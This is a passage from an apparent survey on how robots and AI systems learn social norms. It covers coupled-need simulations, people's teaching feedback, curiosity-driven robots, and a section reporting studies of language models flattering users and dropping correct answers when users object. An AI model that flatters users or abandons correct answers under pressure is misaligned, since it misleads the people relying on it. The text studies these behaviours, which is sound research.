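An agent's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the feeder's energy is high and its partner's is low. Without coupling, the feeder eats, because eating keeps its drive at 0.05, while passing food raises the expected value to about 0.35 because the feeder may run low. Coupling adds half the partner's drive to the feeder's own. Eating then leaves the total at 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55, while passing lowers it to about 0.37 on average, so passing is better. If both are low, eating gives 1.55 and passing gives 3.02, so eating is better. The coupled feeder therefore eats when its own energy is low and passes food when only its partner's is low.

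The agents learned the behavior this arithmetic predicts. Feeders without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could observe the partner's energy. Coupled feeders kept both agents functioning for long periods. Those that couldn't observe the partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could were more likely to pass it when the partner was low on energy.

In a second simulation, the feeder had to fetch the food and carry it along a row of five positions. Yoshida and Man also removed its direct access to the partner's energy. The same fixed network turned each agent's energy level into an outward expression of five numbers. The feeder learned a decoder that inferred its own energy from its expressions, then applied it to its partner's expressions. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs.

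| Feeder | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner's decoded state, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled, no observation | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled, and observes the decoded state | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent that started at the ideal level and never ate would last 333 steps, so the uncoupled feeders probably gave their partners almost no food. Surprisingly, coupling prolonged survival even when the decoder was random (last column), which it had not done in the first simulation. Yoshida and Man suspect that the continuous energy levels are responsible, but they leave the question open. A rough signal that varies with the partner's state may sometimes be enough to prolong survival.

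In the third simulation, both agents could move around a two-dimensional field. If an agent's energy fell too low, or occasionally if it had an accident, it could no longer move and depended on the other for food. Again, agents helped only when they were coupled.

Yoshida and Man conclude that noticing another's need doesn't motivate help unless the need affects one's own state. Their simulations support this less strongly than it may seem. As they point out, they set up the first one so that a feeder whose state wasn't coupled to its partner's could only lose by sharing. Agents also got no reward for staying alive longer. If they had, an uncoupled feeder would have had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive, because the partner's death ended the run for both.

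Sharing food also differs from following a norm. A coupled agent would take Anna's lunch to feed a hungry partner, since Anna's energy isn't in its formula. Adding her would help, but the formula is a sum, so gains could still outweigh harms, as with the shove and the eleven coffees. With a weight of 0.5, the agent accepts any harm to its partner that is less than twice its own gain. An agent that relies on expressions could also be satisfied with a partner who only looks well fed.

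On the four tests, these agents do little better than Baraglia's robot. They help without being told to, and the better-informed ones adjust their help to the partner's condition. But none of them had a forbidden act to avoid, a rule to extend or a third party to correct.

### Does concern about harm need a vulnerable body?

In *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (*Science Robotics*, 2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man and colleagues argue more broadly that a machine must itself be vulnerable and share in the states of others to be concerned about harm. They warn that a machine that only recognises and displays emotions may behave like a sociopath, who understands other people's distress but isn't moved by it.

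Baraglia's robot predicts people's actions quite well, but it would help them do harm because nothing that happens to anyone affects it. It can still give useful help without any needs of its own, so the argument has to be about concern, not helping in general.

The simulations support sharing states more than vulnerability as an explanation for helping. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a feedback loop in which a poor internal state makes it harder to look after oneself, so only the agents in the two-dimensional field were vulnerable. In the other two simulations, an agent short of energy could still eat, fetch and carry as well as before, until the run ended. Yet coupled agents helped in all three. A designer could also delete the feeder's own need from the formula and keep only the partner's. The feeder would still have reason to pass food. It would soon starve if it needed to eat,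 but a machine that needs no food could keep helping indefinitely.

One argument for vulnerability is that a body gives a machine a way to understand what others need, as when the decoder learns from the agent's own states. This works in the simulation because both agents produce expressions in exactly the same way. People and robots don't, so Boucenna, Gaussier and Hafemeister needed a partner who mirrored the robot. A robot could also learn to recognise distress from labelled examples, without internal states of its own to compare.

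The other reply, that concern without a stake is only a number a designer added and could remove, also applies to the coupling weight of 0.5, which the designer chose and could set to 0. Vulnerability also has a drawback, because it gives the machine interests that compete with ours. When both simulated agents were hungry, the feeder ate first. A nurse robot that put its own battery before its patient would be worse than one with no needs at all, unless its designers gave the patient far more weight.

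Large models have no standard counterpart to a coupled need. The reward in preference training guides changes to the network, but it isn't a reserve that runs down as the model works and must be restored by the model. Developers could give an agent such a reserve and tie it to its users' welfare, or reward their welfare directly without one. Either way, they would need a measure of users' welfare that is harder to satisfy than one based on whether users look content.

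## How people teach, and what their feedback means

The designers of the robots described so far decided in advance what value to assign to a frown, a push or a "no". Those values work only if people give feedback the way the program uses it. In reinforcement learning, a reward concerns what the learner has just done, and the same act in the same situation should earn the same reward each time. Since about 2005, researchers have tested these assumptions by watching people teach simple agents. The agents learned to bake a cake or chase rats rather than follow norms, but a robot that learns norms from praise and blame depends on the same assumptions.

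### Rewards for things not yet done

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, fill a tray with the batter and put it in the oven. She learned by ordinary Q-learning, in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. Participants could teach her only by using the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1. They could click on an object to mark a reward as being about it, but the program ignored these marks and applied every reward to the whole situation. All but one of the participants succeeded.

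The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many participants used them as hints. In the clearest case, 15 of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Sophie had done nothing useful with the object yet, so the praise could only mean that it should use the object next. A Q-learner credits such rewards to what it has just done, so a robot that bumps into a chair, turns towards the shelf of common cups and hears an encouraging "yes!" may learn to bump into chairs.

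Participants also praised more than they blamed. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most participants already favored praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several said they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on blame because a Q-learner doesn't visibly react to it. The lack of a visible reaction is easier to fix, for example by having the robot undo an action after someone blames it.

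The teachers also learned as training went on. They began giving more rewards per action, apparently because they noticed that the rewards helped, although a Q-learner benefits most from early rewards. Many tried the object rewards at first but stopped when they saw that these rewards made no difference.

After watching people teach, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes to the learner: a way for people to give guidance as well as feedback, behaviour that makes the learning process visible, and a response to errors. The original program had treated people's useful hints as feedback. In a companion paper, also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) added guidance to the simulated robot and ran a second user study. They report significant improvements on several measures of learning.

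### What silence means

Tan and colleagues' program sometimes treated silence as consent. Whether silence means consent depends on the teacher, as Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) found in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. Participants taught an animated dog to run towards rats, which appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen. After each run, participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

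The first two studies included many people from dog-training forums. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. Trainers usually punished wrong moves and ignored correct ones in only six sessions, and in the other three they rarely responded at all.

In Loftin and colleagues' model, a trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent after a move that seems correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. A trainer who mostly gives rewards might have ε = 0.1, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. The probability of silence is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after a correct move and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 after a wrong one. If the move was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, it is 82% likely to be wrong given silence. For a trainer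 who mostly punishes, the two values of μ are swapped, and the move is 82% likely to be right given silence. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely after a right or wrong move, so the learner can't infer anything from it.

One program in the first study used this model and assumed that trainers respond to nearly everything. It learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treated feedback as numbers. The second study had a larger share of dog trainers, who ignored mistakes more often, and the same program succeeded in only 23% of sessions. A version that inferred each trainer's habits from their earlier feedback succeeded in 50%.

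*Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, describes a further study in which teachers behaved differently. The 211 teachers were paid online workers who could earn a bonus if the agent learned the task. They responded to both right and wrong moves in 86% of the sessions analysed, and replacing the dog with a picture of a robot made no significant difference. The researchers estimate that about 3.4% of the workers' explicit feedback was wrong in the sessions with a dog or a robot, compared with 8.5% in the first two studies. People teaching a household robot will rarely have such a clear incentive to comment on everything.

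### Praise as a comparison

Even people who respond promptly to a learner's actions may praise an act one day and criticise it the next. For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a green area. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels including a mild electric shock at the negative end and treats at the positive end. The researchers had told them that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and it behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. Bad dogs walked straight through the green area, alright dogs took a needlessly long way round and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

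In the third round every dog took the long way round. Its first step earned an average of +9.8 from people who had been watching a bad dog, −18.3 from those with an alright dog and −10.8 from those with a good one. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, because it depends on what the learner currently tends to do. They model it with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

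where Q(s, a) is again the total reward to expect after an action, and V(s) is the total to expect if the learner behaves as it usually does. Feedback is then positive for an improvement, negative for a relapse and zero for business as usual.

The model correctly predicts the sign of people's feedback in two of the three groups, but not for the alright dog. When that dog took the long way round for the third time, it was doing what it always did, so its advantage was zero, yet people gave it clearly negative feedback. Perhaps they were comparing the dog with what they expected after two rounds of training.

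Suppose a robot that fetches coffee always takes Anna's mug without asking. To Anna this is worth 0, being asked first is worth 6, and the robot using a common cup is worth 10, because then she keeps her mug and nobody interrupts her. One day the robot asks first, and she praises it for the improvement. Once it has made a habit of asking, it tries a common cup, and she praises it again.

| Robot's habit | What it tries | Anna's praise | Read as a reward | Read as a comparison |
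|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the mug | Asking first | 6 − 0 = 6 | Asking is worth 6 | Asking is worth 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Asking first | Using a common cup | 10 − 6 = 4 | The cup is worth 4 | The cup is worth 6 + 4 = 10 |

A robot that treats praise as ordinary reward concludes that asking Anna is better than using a common cup, so it goes back to interrupting her every morning. She now expects this, so she says nothing that would correct it. Counting her silence as a reward of 0 wouldn't help for long. The robot's estimate of any habit's value would drift towards 0 once she stopped praising it, until the robot had almost no reason to prefer a common cup to her mug. A robot that reads praise as a comparison with what it was doing before adds the praise to the value of that earlier behavior, and so ranks the common cup first, as Anna does.

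MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, gets the same result without keeping a tally. It uses each piece of feedback directly to make the act more or less likely. Anna's 4 for the common cup therefore makes the robot less likely to ask, and further praise strengthens this effect until the robot always uses a common cup.

The researchers produced the same kind of failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, using an older method called TAMER, which learns how much reward to expect for each act. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay put when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot drove off. That single reward was so much less than the robot had previously received for staying that its estimate for staying fell below its estimate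 for driving. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any reward for staying makes staying more likely. COACH also learned five other behaviours in less than two minutes each, though the only trainer was a researcher who knew how it worked.

Whether a robot treats feedback as a reward or as a comparison matters more when it is learning norms. Suppose a colleague praises a robot for pushing past people more gently than it did yesterday. A robot that treats the praise as a reward learns that gentle pushing is good, while one that treats it as a comparison learns only that gentle pushing is better than what it did before, and can still learn not to push at all.

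COACH has weaknesses too. If people praise a robot to encourage it, as Sophie's teachers may have done, COACH strengthens whatever the robot was doing at the time. It also relies on teachers knowing how the robot usually behaves. If Anna sees the robot only when it performs well, she will judge its acts against too high a standard.

### Routines that teacher and learner share

People avoid many misunderstandings of this kind by teaching in familiar routines. *Pragmatic Frames for Teaching and Learning in Human–Robot Interaction* (Vollmer, Wrede and colleagues, 2016) takes an example from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who studied a mother reading picture books with her son. She says "Look!" and points, asks him what he sees, lets him answer, responds, and then gives the right word. Because the order hardly varies, the child can tell which word to learn and what it refers to. Vollmer and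 colleagues call such a routine a pragmatic frame, and they call the place for new information the slot.

Deechee had no slot for a particular kind of information, and its program stored the most emphasised word of every utterance, whatever the speaker was trying to teach. A household might instead settle into a routine in which the robot stops at a "no" and waits for the reason. The robot would then take "That's Casey's" as the reason, and would point to another object to check whether the rule covers that too.

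Vollmer and colleagues reviewed 15 papers on robots that learn words or actions from people. Designers had mostly programmed a single fixed routine to suit the learning algorithm, and an experimenter often had to signal when a lesson began and ended. In one system, the robot repeated every command and waited for the user to say "yes". People teaching children switch between many routines and invent new ones with each child. They argue that robots' inflexibility has kept them from learning many different tasks from ordinary users. This explanation is plausible, but it is based only on reading the papers, and nobody had compared the same robot with few routines and with many. The review left out work on robots that learn social cues.

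A learner can improve the teaching it receives by showing what it has understood. Parents simplify and exaggerate their movements when they show infants how to do something, and Ugur, Nagai and colleagues point out in *Staged Development of Robot Skills* (2015) that the infant's responses influence how parents adjust these movements. Breazeal describes the same effect with robots in *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people* (2009). When her robot Kismet used its gaze and eyebrows to signal whose turn it was to speak, people slowed down to a pace it could manage.

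A robot's signals can also attract help that doesn't teach it norms. *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, by Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues, compared two versions of a robot dog exploring a play mat. Adults looked after the version that often called for attention more than the independent one, and they liked it better. Such care would satisfy the need for company that Rolf, Crook and Steil proposed, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the robot what people object to.

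### From teachers to raters

Preference training avoids several of these problems because raters usually just choose between two finished answers. They can't reward a future act, favour both answers to be encouraging, or stay silent. They can also see what each answer is being compared with. In the coffee example, one rater would prefer asking to taking the mug, another would prefer the common cup to asking, and a reward model trained on both judgments could rank all three acts correctly. Comparing answers therefore provides much of what COACH was built to provide.

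But raters convey less than teachers do. A rater who finds both answers bad can only choose the less bad one, and if no pair includes the common cup, asking will look best. Raters can't suggest what the model should try next, and they usually don't see whether it has learned from their last judgment, so they can't adapt their teaching as Sophie's teachers did. Loftin and colleagues' best program needed a history with each trainer to learn what that person's silence meant. A developer who collects scattered judgments from many strangers doesn't have that history.

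The earlier problems recur with feedback from real users. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it probably depends on what the user has come to expect, and users can always choose not to respond. MacGlashan and colleagues note that Cobot, an early chat agent that learned from people in an online chat room, ran into trouble because their feedback dwindled.

Users also tend to judge an answer before they know how it works out. Someone who asks whether it is all right to borrow Anna's mug may like hearing yes and give the answer a thumbs-up before Anna comes back. *Position* (2026), a position paper on large models and well-being, argues that ratings over such short periods reward a model for affirming what users believe. It notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), OpenAI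 explained in 2025 that training had given too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked.

### Where flattery comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how preference training can turn raters' slight preference for answers that agree with the user into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user wrongly believes that Anna doesn't mind people taking her mug, and the model agrees in 30% of its answers before preference training. Suppose also that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time. The reward model's formula then scores agreeing answers ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher.

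In the idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Because the raters preferred agreement by 60 to 40, the odds of agreement are multiplied by 1.5^β. With β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 39%, and with β = 5, it rises to 76%. If the model never agreed with the false belief before training, it would not agree with it afterwards either.

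Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the scores of agreeing answers just enough to stop agreement from rising, which in this example means subtracting 0.41. In their experiments, score differences of this kind were common and changed flattery in every set-up they tried.

Most flattery may nevertheless begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. They measured whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, whether it sides with the user's stated opinions, and whether it spares the feelings of people who ask for advice, including some whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. After training on example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after the preference training that followed. Preference training raised the score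 in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 80% to 82% during preference training, and then to 94% in a later stage that used automatically verifiable rewards.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples contributes more to flattery than human preferences do. The two are hard to separate, though, because developers often use answers written by earlier models as examples, and those models may have learned to flatter from human ratings.

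Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that "sycophancy" refers to two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When a question came with a claim about the answer, every model deferred to the claim to some extent, even after pretraining alone, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Such deference can be sensible, and a network could easily learn it from text.

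The other behaviour is giving way to a user who disagrees. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models with only pretraining mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training gave way more often than the model it was built from. If the user named a different answer, the further-trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases, and most did so almost as readily when they had been confident as when they had not. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would give way less when it had good reason to be sure.

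The two studies' results seem to conflict for models that had only been pretrained, which gave up correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases in Yang and colleagues' test. But the objections in that test escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, so it probably also measured how readily models defer to claims.

Giving way is the more worrying behaviour for norms, because a model might tell a user to leave Anna's mug alone and then drop the point as soon as the user objects. This is a guess, since Yao and colleagues tested factual questions. Their main tests also used models of only seven or eight billion parameters that answered without reasoning first. Approval can clearly amplify flattery, but these studies make it unlikely to be the only source. It is still unknown how much approval contributes in the leading commercial models, whose developers can also draw on users' reactions.

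### Can scale and written rules make up for poor interaction?

Preference training can draw on far more judgments than a robot gets from one teacher in a few minutes, which a developer might see as a substitute for rich interaction. The extra judgments largely cancel out random mistakes, but not biases that raters share. If five raters each err 8.5% of the time, like the trainers in Loftin and colleagues' first two studies, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.5% of the time. But if each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring an answer that agrees with the user, the majority will prefer it 68% of the time, and adding more raters raises that figure further.

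Guidelines and written principles are meant to counter raters' preference for answers that agree with them. A guideline can require raters to check the facts before they consider the tone. In constitutional AI, one principle can be that the model shouldn't endorse a claim just because the user believes it. Unlike a click on the preferred answer, a written rule can include reasons and exceptions. But the model that applies the principles may have learned the same preference for agreement as the model it judges.

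The differences between Yao and colleagues' models support the developer's reply. When the user suggested another answer, OLMo 2 abandoned all of its highest-confidence correct answers, whereas Qwen2.5 abandoned about a quarter of its own. Preference training made Tülu 3 switch answers less often than it had after training on example answers. So a model can learn to resist such suggestions without a lasting relationship with any teacher. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible, so guidelines or principles may not be the cause.

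Large models also have an advantage over Sophie and the TurtleBot because their training text contains many examples of praise in context. They can often tell whether praise means "good" or only "better than yesterday". Preference training makes little use of this ability because it reduces a rater's judgment to a choice between two answers. Feedback in words would preserve more of what the rater meant.

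A robot can also make up for thin feedback by leading the lesson itself and asking for the information it needs, which Vollmer and colleagues call active learning. After Anna first praised it, the coffee robot could have asked whether she would prefer it to use a common cup, and her answer would have settled what her praise left unclear. A large model can ask such questions in conversation, but questions that only invite approval, such as "Was that all right?", help less.

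Written rules work best for standards that hold almost everywhere, such as honesty about facts. They can't cover whether Anna minds lending her mug on Fridays. Neither a distant rater nor the colleague who wants the mug is in a good position to judge that, so somebody has to ask Anna, and the system has to remember her answer.

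## What curiosity-driven robots learn, and what they do not

A household robot that learned only from praise and scolding would learn nothing for most of the day, when nobody is teaching it. Developmental roboticists have therefore given many robots an intrinsic motivation, a reward that the robot generates itself, for instance when its predictions improve. They call such robots curious, though the word describes only where the reward comes from. Because a curious robot picks its own activities, researchers can use it to study how much social behaviour arises without any social reward. It is also likely to cause trouble, because it can learn a lot by exploring other people's drawers, bags and mugs.

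### Novelty, surprise and competence

Psychologists first described intrinsically motivated behaviour as behaviour performed for its own sake. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, finds this too vague and defines intrinsic motivations by their function, as processes that can drive a learner to acquire knowledge and skills when no extrinsic motivation does. Extrinsic motivations concern material resources such as food in animals, and the user's goals in robots. Hunger returns whenever the body runs short of food, whereas an intrinsic motivation tends to disappear for good once the learner has acquired the relevant knowledge.

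Robot curiosity comes in three main kinds, which differ in what the robot measures. For novelty, the robot compares what it perceives with its memory, so a mug it has never seen is novel. For surprise, it predicts what will happen and compares the prediction with the result. A familiar mug can still be surprising, for example if the robot expects it to be empty and it contains coffee. For competence, the robot measures how well it achieves a goal, such as getting the mug to the sink unbroken, over one or more attempts. According to Baldassarre, researchers often confuse novelty with surprise.

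A designer can reward either the level of such a measure or its change, and the choice matters a great deal when the measure is surprise.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe what can happen when a robot simply seeks out whatever it predicts worst. It may run into a wall at full speed again and again, because it can never predict exactly how it will bounce. It learns nothing from this and may damage itself. Their alternative is to reward learning progress, the fall in the robot's prediction error over time:

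progress = earlier average error − current average error

In the version that Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006), in *Discovering communication*, set out in full, each average typically covers 26 errors, and the earlier one ends 15 attempts before the current one. Suppose a robot alone in an office can look at a blank wall, watch static on a broken television or pull at a drawer:

| Activity | Earlier error | Current error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
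|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Watching static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Pulling at the drawer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error keeps watching a screen of static, because the static stays unpredictable. If the robot is instead rewarded for reducing its error, it ignores both the static and a wall it can already predict, and pulls at a drawer, which it can still learn about. Once it knows the drawer well, its error might fall only from 0.05 to 0.04. The reward is then 0.01, and almost any other learnable activity would give a larger reward.

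The robot has to compare errors within one kind of activity. If it compared its latest error with the one before, whatever it had been doing, turning from the static to the wall would look like progress of 0.89. It would get more reward by switching back and forth than by learning about the drawer. But nobody can give the robot a complete list of activities in advance, so Oudeyer and colleagues have it build its own. It starts with a single category that covers every situation and action. When a category reaches a set number of examples, the program splits it in two so that the outcomes within each half are as similar as possible. Each category has its own predictor and its own record of errors. At each step, the robot considers a range of possible actions and looks up the category each belongs to. It usually takes the action from the category with the greatest recent progress, and otherwise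 acts at random.

Progress is a noisier signal than error, as Baldassarre points out, and it adjusts slowly. If the errors for the static vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3, the two averages will typically differ by about 0.06 even though the robot is learning nothing. This difference is well below the drawer's 0.20, but it could hide progress on an activity the robot learns slowly.

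Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated wheeled robot that shared a room with a toy. Some of the robot's sounds made the toy jump to it, so the distance between them was always about zero. Others made the toy stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. A third range made the toy move at random. After about 250 steps, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, and later on those that made it stop, but it rarely used those with random effects. Over 100 runs, it learned how its driving affected its distance from the stopped toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

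### A robot dog on a play mat

In the Playground Experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, swing a front leg, and crouch and bite. Its sensors detected only whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. It had no built-in knowledge that biting works only on things within reach, or that it could detect a toy swinging only when looking toward it.

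In the run the paper describes in detail, the dog began with random movements that seldom touched anything. It spent a while just looking around, then biting in all directions, then bashing in all directions. Later it studied how one of the objects moved in and out of view. It went on to bite the toy that could be bitten and finally to bash the one that could be bashed, though nobody had given it either task.

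A run with the real robot took most of a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, used them to build a computer model of the play mat, and ran 200 simulations. In all of them the robot came to bite the right toy repeatedly, and in 78% it came to bash the right one repeatedly. The complete sequence, in which the robot looked around first and made aimless attempts before successful ones, occurred in 34%. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this mixture of regularity and variety to infant development, in which some infants crawl before they can sit.

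After each action, the robot dog waited until the toys had come to rest, so that every action started from the same conditions. This made learning manageable, but it also meant that nothing the robot did had lasting consequences. If it had knocked a mug off a table, the mug would have been back in place a second later. This limitation matters more for learning norms than it did for the original experiment.

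### The robot that answered

The best-known social result comes from Oudeyer and Kaplan's extended version of the experiment, in which the learning robot could also hear sounds and make its own, controlling their pitch and length. A second AIBO, which the researchers called the adult, sat out of reach. They programmed it to imitate the learner's calls in a lower voice, but only if the learner was looking at it while calling.

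The learner didn't know that its voice was different from its legs or that the adult was different from a toy. It first tried out biting, looking, calling and bashing separately, and sometimes barked at the toy or tried to bite the adult. Next it worked out which toy to bite and which to bash. Finally, it concentrated on calling to the adult and listening to the answers. Oudeyer and Kaplan think this came last because sounds, which can vary continuously in pitch and length, are harder to predict than whether the robot has a toy in its mouth. They saw the same broad order in most runs, but didn't report how many runs they did or how often the order didn't appear.

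Rolf, Crook and Steil wanted to build a need for company into their robot. Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot had no such need, yet it ended up spending its time on the one object that answered. A learner can therefore become drawn to a social partner without any social reward, because the partner's responses are learnable and take some time to learn.

The researchers acknowledge that they had made this outcome likely. The only possible effect of calling was to get an answer from the adult, and the adult always answered in the same way. The researchers reply that the robot's motivation was still not specific to communication, since the same reward had led it to the toys. This is fair, but it doesn't show how long the attraction would last. Once the robot could predict the imitations perfectly, its progress would fall to zero and it would turn to something else. Half a day may not have been long enough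 for that to happen. Oudeyer and Kaplan expect children to stay interested because conversation, unlike these imitations, keeps presenting new challenges, from the sounds of words to their meanings.

### What a scolding does to a curious robot

Nothing on the play mat was forbidden, and the robot had no way to represent a forbidden act. Suppose the researchers had put Anna's mug among the toys, and Anna had said "No!" whenever the robot bit it. At first the robot would fail to predict her voice. If its prediction error then fell from 0.8 to 0.5, it would get a reward of 0.3, equal to the drop. If no toy gave a reward above 0.2, the scolding would make biting the mug the most rewarding activity on the mat.

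After enough repetitions, the robot predicts the "No!" exactly, the reward disappears and it leaves the mug alone. It would also have stopped if Anna had laughed every time, because laughter is as easy to predict as scolding, though she would probably conclude that it had learned that biting the mug was wrong. If a colleague with a different reaction took her place, the robot would start biting the mug again. Comparing a group of people who always scold with a group who always laugh would be a simple way to check whether a curious robot's good behaviour depends on disapproval.

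This follows from Baldassarre's account of how intrinsic motivations fade. A norm has to keep guiding a learner even after the learner has nothing more to find out about it.

The obvious remedy is to add a penalty to the curiosity reward. Oudeyer and colleagues mention that learning progress can be combined with other rewards in a weighted sum. If Anna's "No!" counts as −0.2, the robot at first gets 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for biting the mug and keeps biting. When its progress falls to 0.1, the total becomes −0.1 and it stops. With a penalty of −1, it would stop as soon as it had learned to expect the penalty. In both cases, disapproval has an effect that laughter would not. Oudeyer and Smith (2016) treat such combinations as normal in living beings, whose curiosity is often only one of several motivations and may conflict with the others.

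The robot still has to bite the mug at least once to learn about the penalty. Engineers who add curiosity to reinforcement learning usually accept such mistakes during training. Baldassarre describes programs that received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states in video games where points are rare. These bonuses fade as the states become familiar, so they tend not to distort the final strategy. Only that strategy matters in a game, but an office robot that reads everybody's letters while learning has invaded their privacy, even if it never does so again.

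### Guidance from people

People can steer a curious robot without rewarding or punishing it. Oudeyer and colleagues use the term "progress niche" for an activity that is neither too easy nor too hard for a particular learner at a particular time. They relate it to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the activities just beyond what a child has mastered, into which adults lead the child. An adult can create a progress niche by simplifying a game or taking turns predictably. But the adult can't make any activity they like a niche, because that depends on the learner's own progress. Oudeyer and colleagues observe that it is hard to get a baby to play with the toy an adult has chosen if there are keys or magazines lying around.

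This suggests that people could distract a robot instead of forbidding an action. If the robot is about to bite the mug, Anna can put down something it will learn about faster. This would work on the play mat and is gentler than pushing the robot's arm, but it protects the mug only while the robot has something else it can learn about faster.

Nguyen's robots ask people to demonstrate movements. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) instead simulated robots that explore out of curiosity and learn to carry out commands such as "push red cube". They want to explain how infants generalise from so little experience when large language models need billions of words or word fragments. Such commands are easier to learn from exploration than prohibitions are. A robot that happens to push the red cube produces an example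 of what the command means. But nearly everything the robot does, including sitting still, complies with "Don't push the red cube", so examples of obedience reveal very little about what the prohibition means.

Cédric Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of language in 2022. They build on another idea of Vygotsky's, that children learn to guide themselves with the speech others have used to guide them, first aloud and then silently. An artificial agent that sets its own goals could likewise learn from what people tell it and later use language to guide its thinking and choose its goals. For norms, this would mean that a robot that had often heard "That's Anna's" could produce the sentence itself when it came across her umbrella in an empty office. If it then left the umbrella there because of the sentence, it would pass the test of unprompted compliance and also extend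 the rule to a new object.

The proposal depends on that second step, because an inner sentence can guide the robot only if it changes the value of the action it describes. Curiosity does not make that happen. Deechee, for example, said "no" to itself while its arm continued towards a forbidden box. The proposal explains how social guidance could remain available when nobody is around, but the designers would still have to make that guidance affect what the robot does.

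### Purposes, desires and goals

In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) tried to work out in general terms how people could set limits on a curious robot. They start from two problems with such robots, which waste time on skills nobody needs and do things their users would not want, such as searching someone's bag or entering a forbidden room. Both are to be expected from a robot that seeks learning progress. A closed bag holds objects it has not yet examined, and its predictions about a room it has never entered are poor but could soon improve.

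The framework separates what people want from what the robot pursues. A purpose is what a user or designer wants the robot to do, learn or avoid in any setting, such as "fruit sorted into different containers". A desire is the robot's internal counterpart to a purpose. (Baldassarre and colleagues call desires "robot purposes" in a later revision of the paper.) A goal is the specific form a purpose or desire takes in a particular setting, such as apples in the pot and pears on the plate.

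A robot's desires are either needs or missions. Designers build in the needs, such as keeping the battery charged, meeting people, or curiosity, the need to acquire new knowledge. The robot acquires missions during its life, mostly from its users. Designers can also build in ethical constraints as needs, so that the robot doesn't have to break a rule to learn it.

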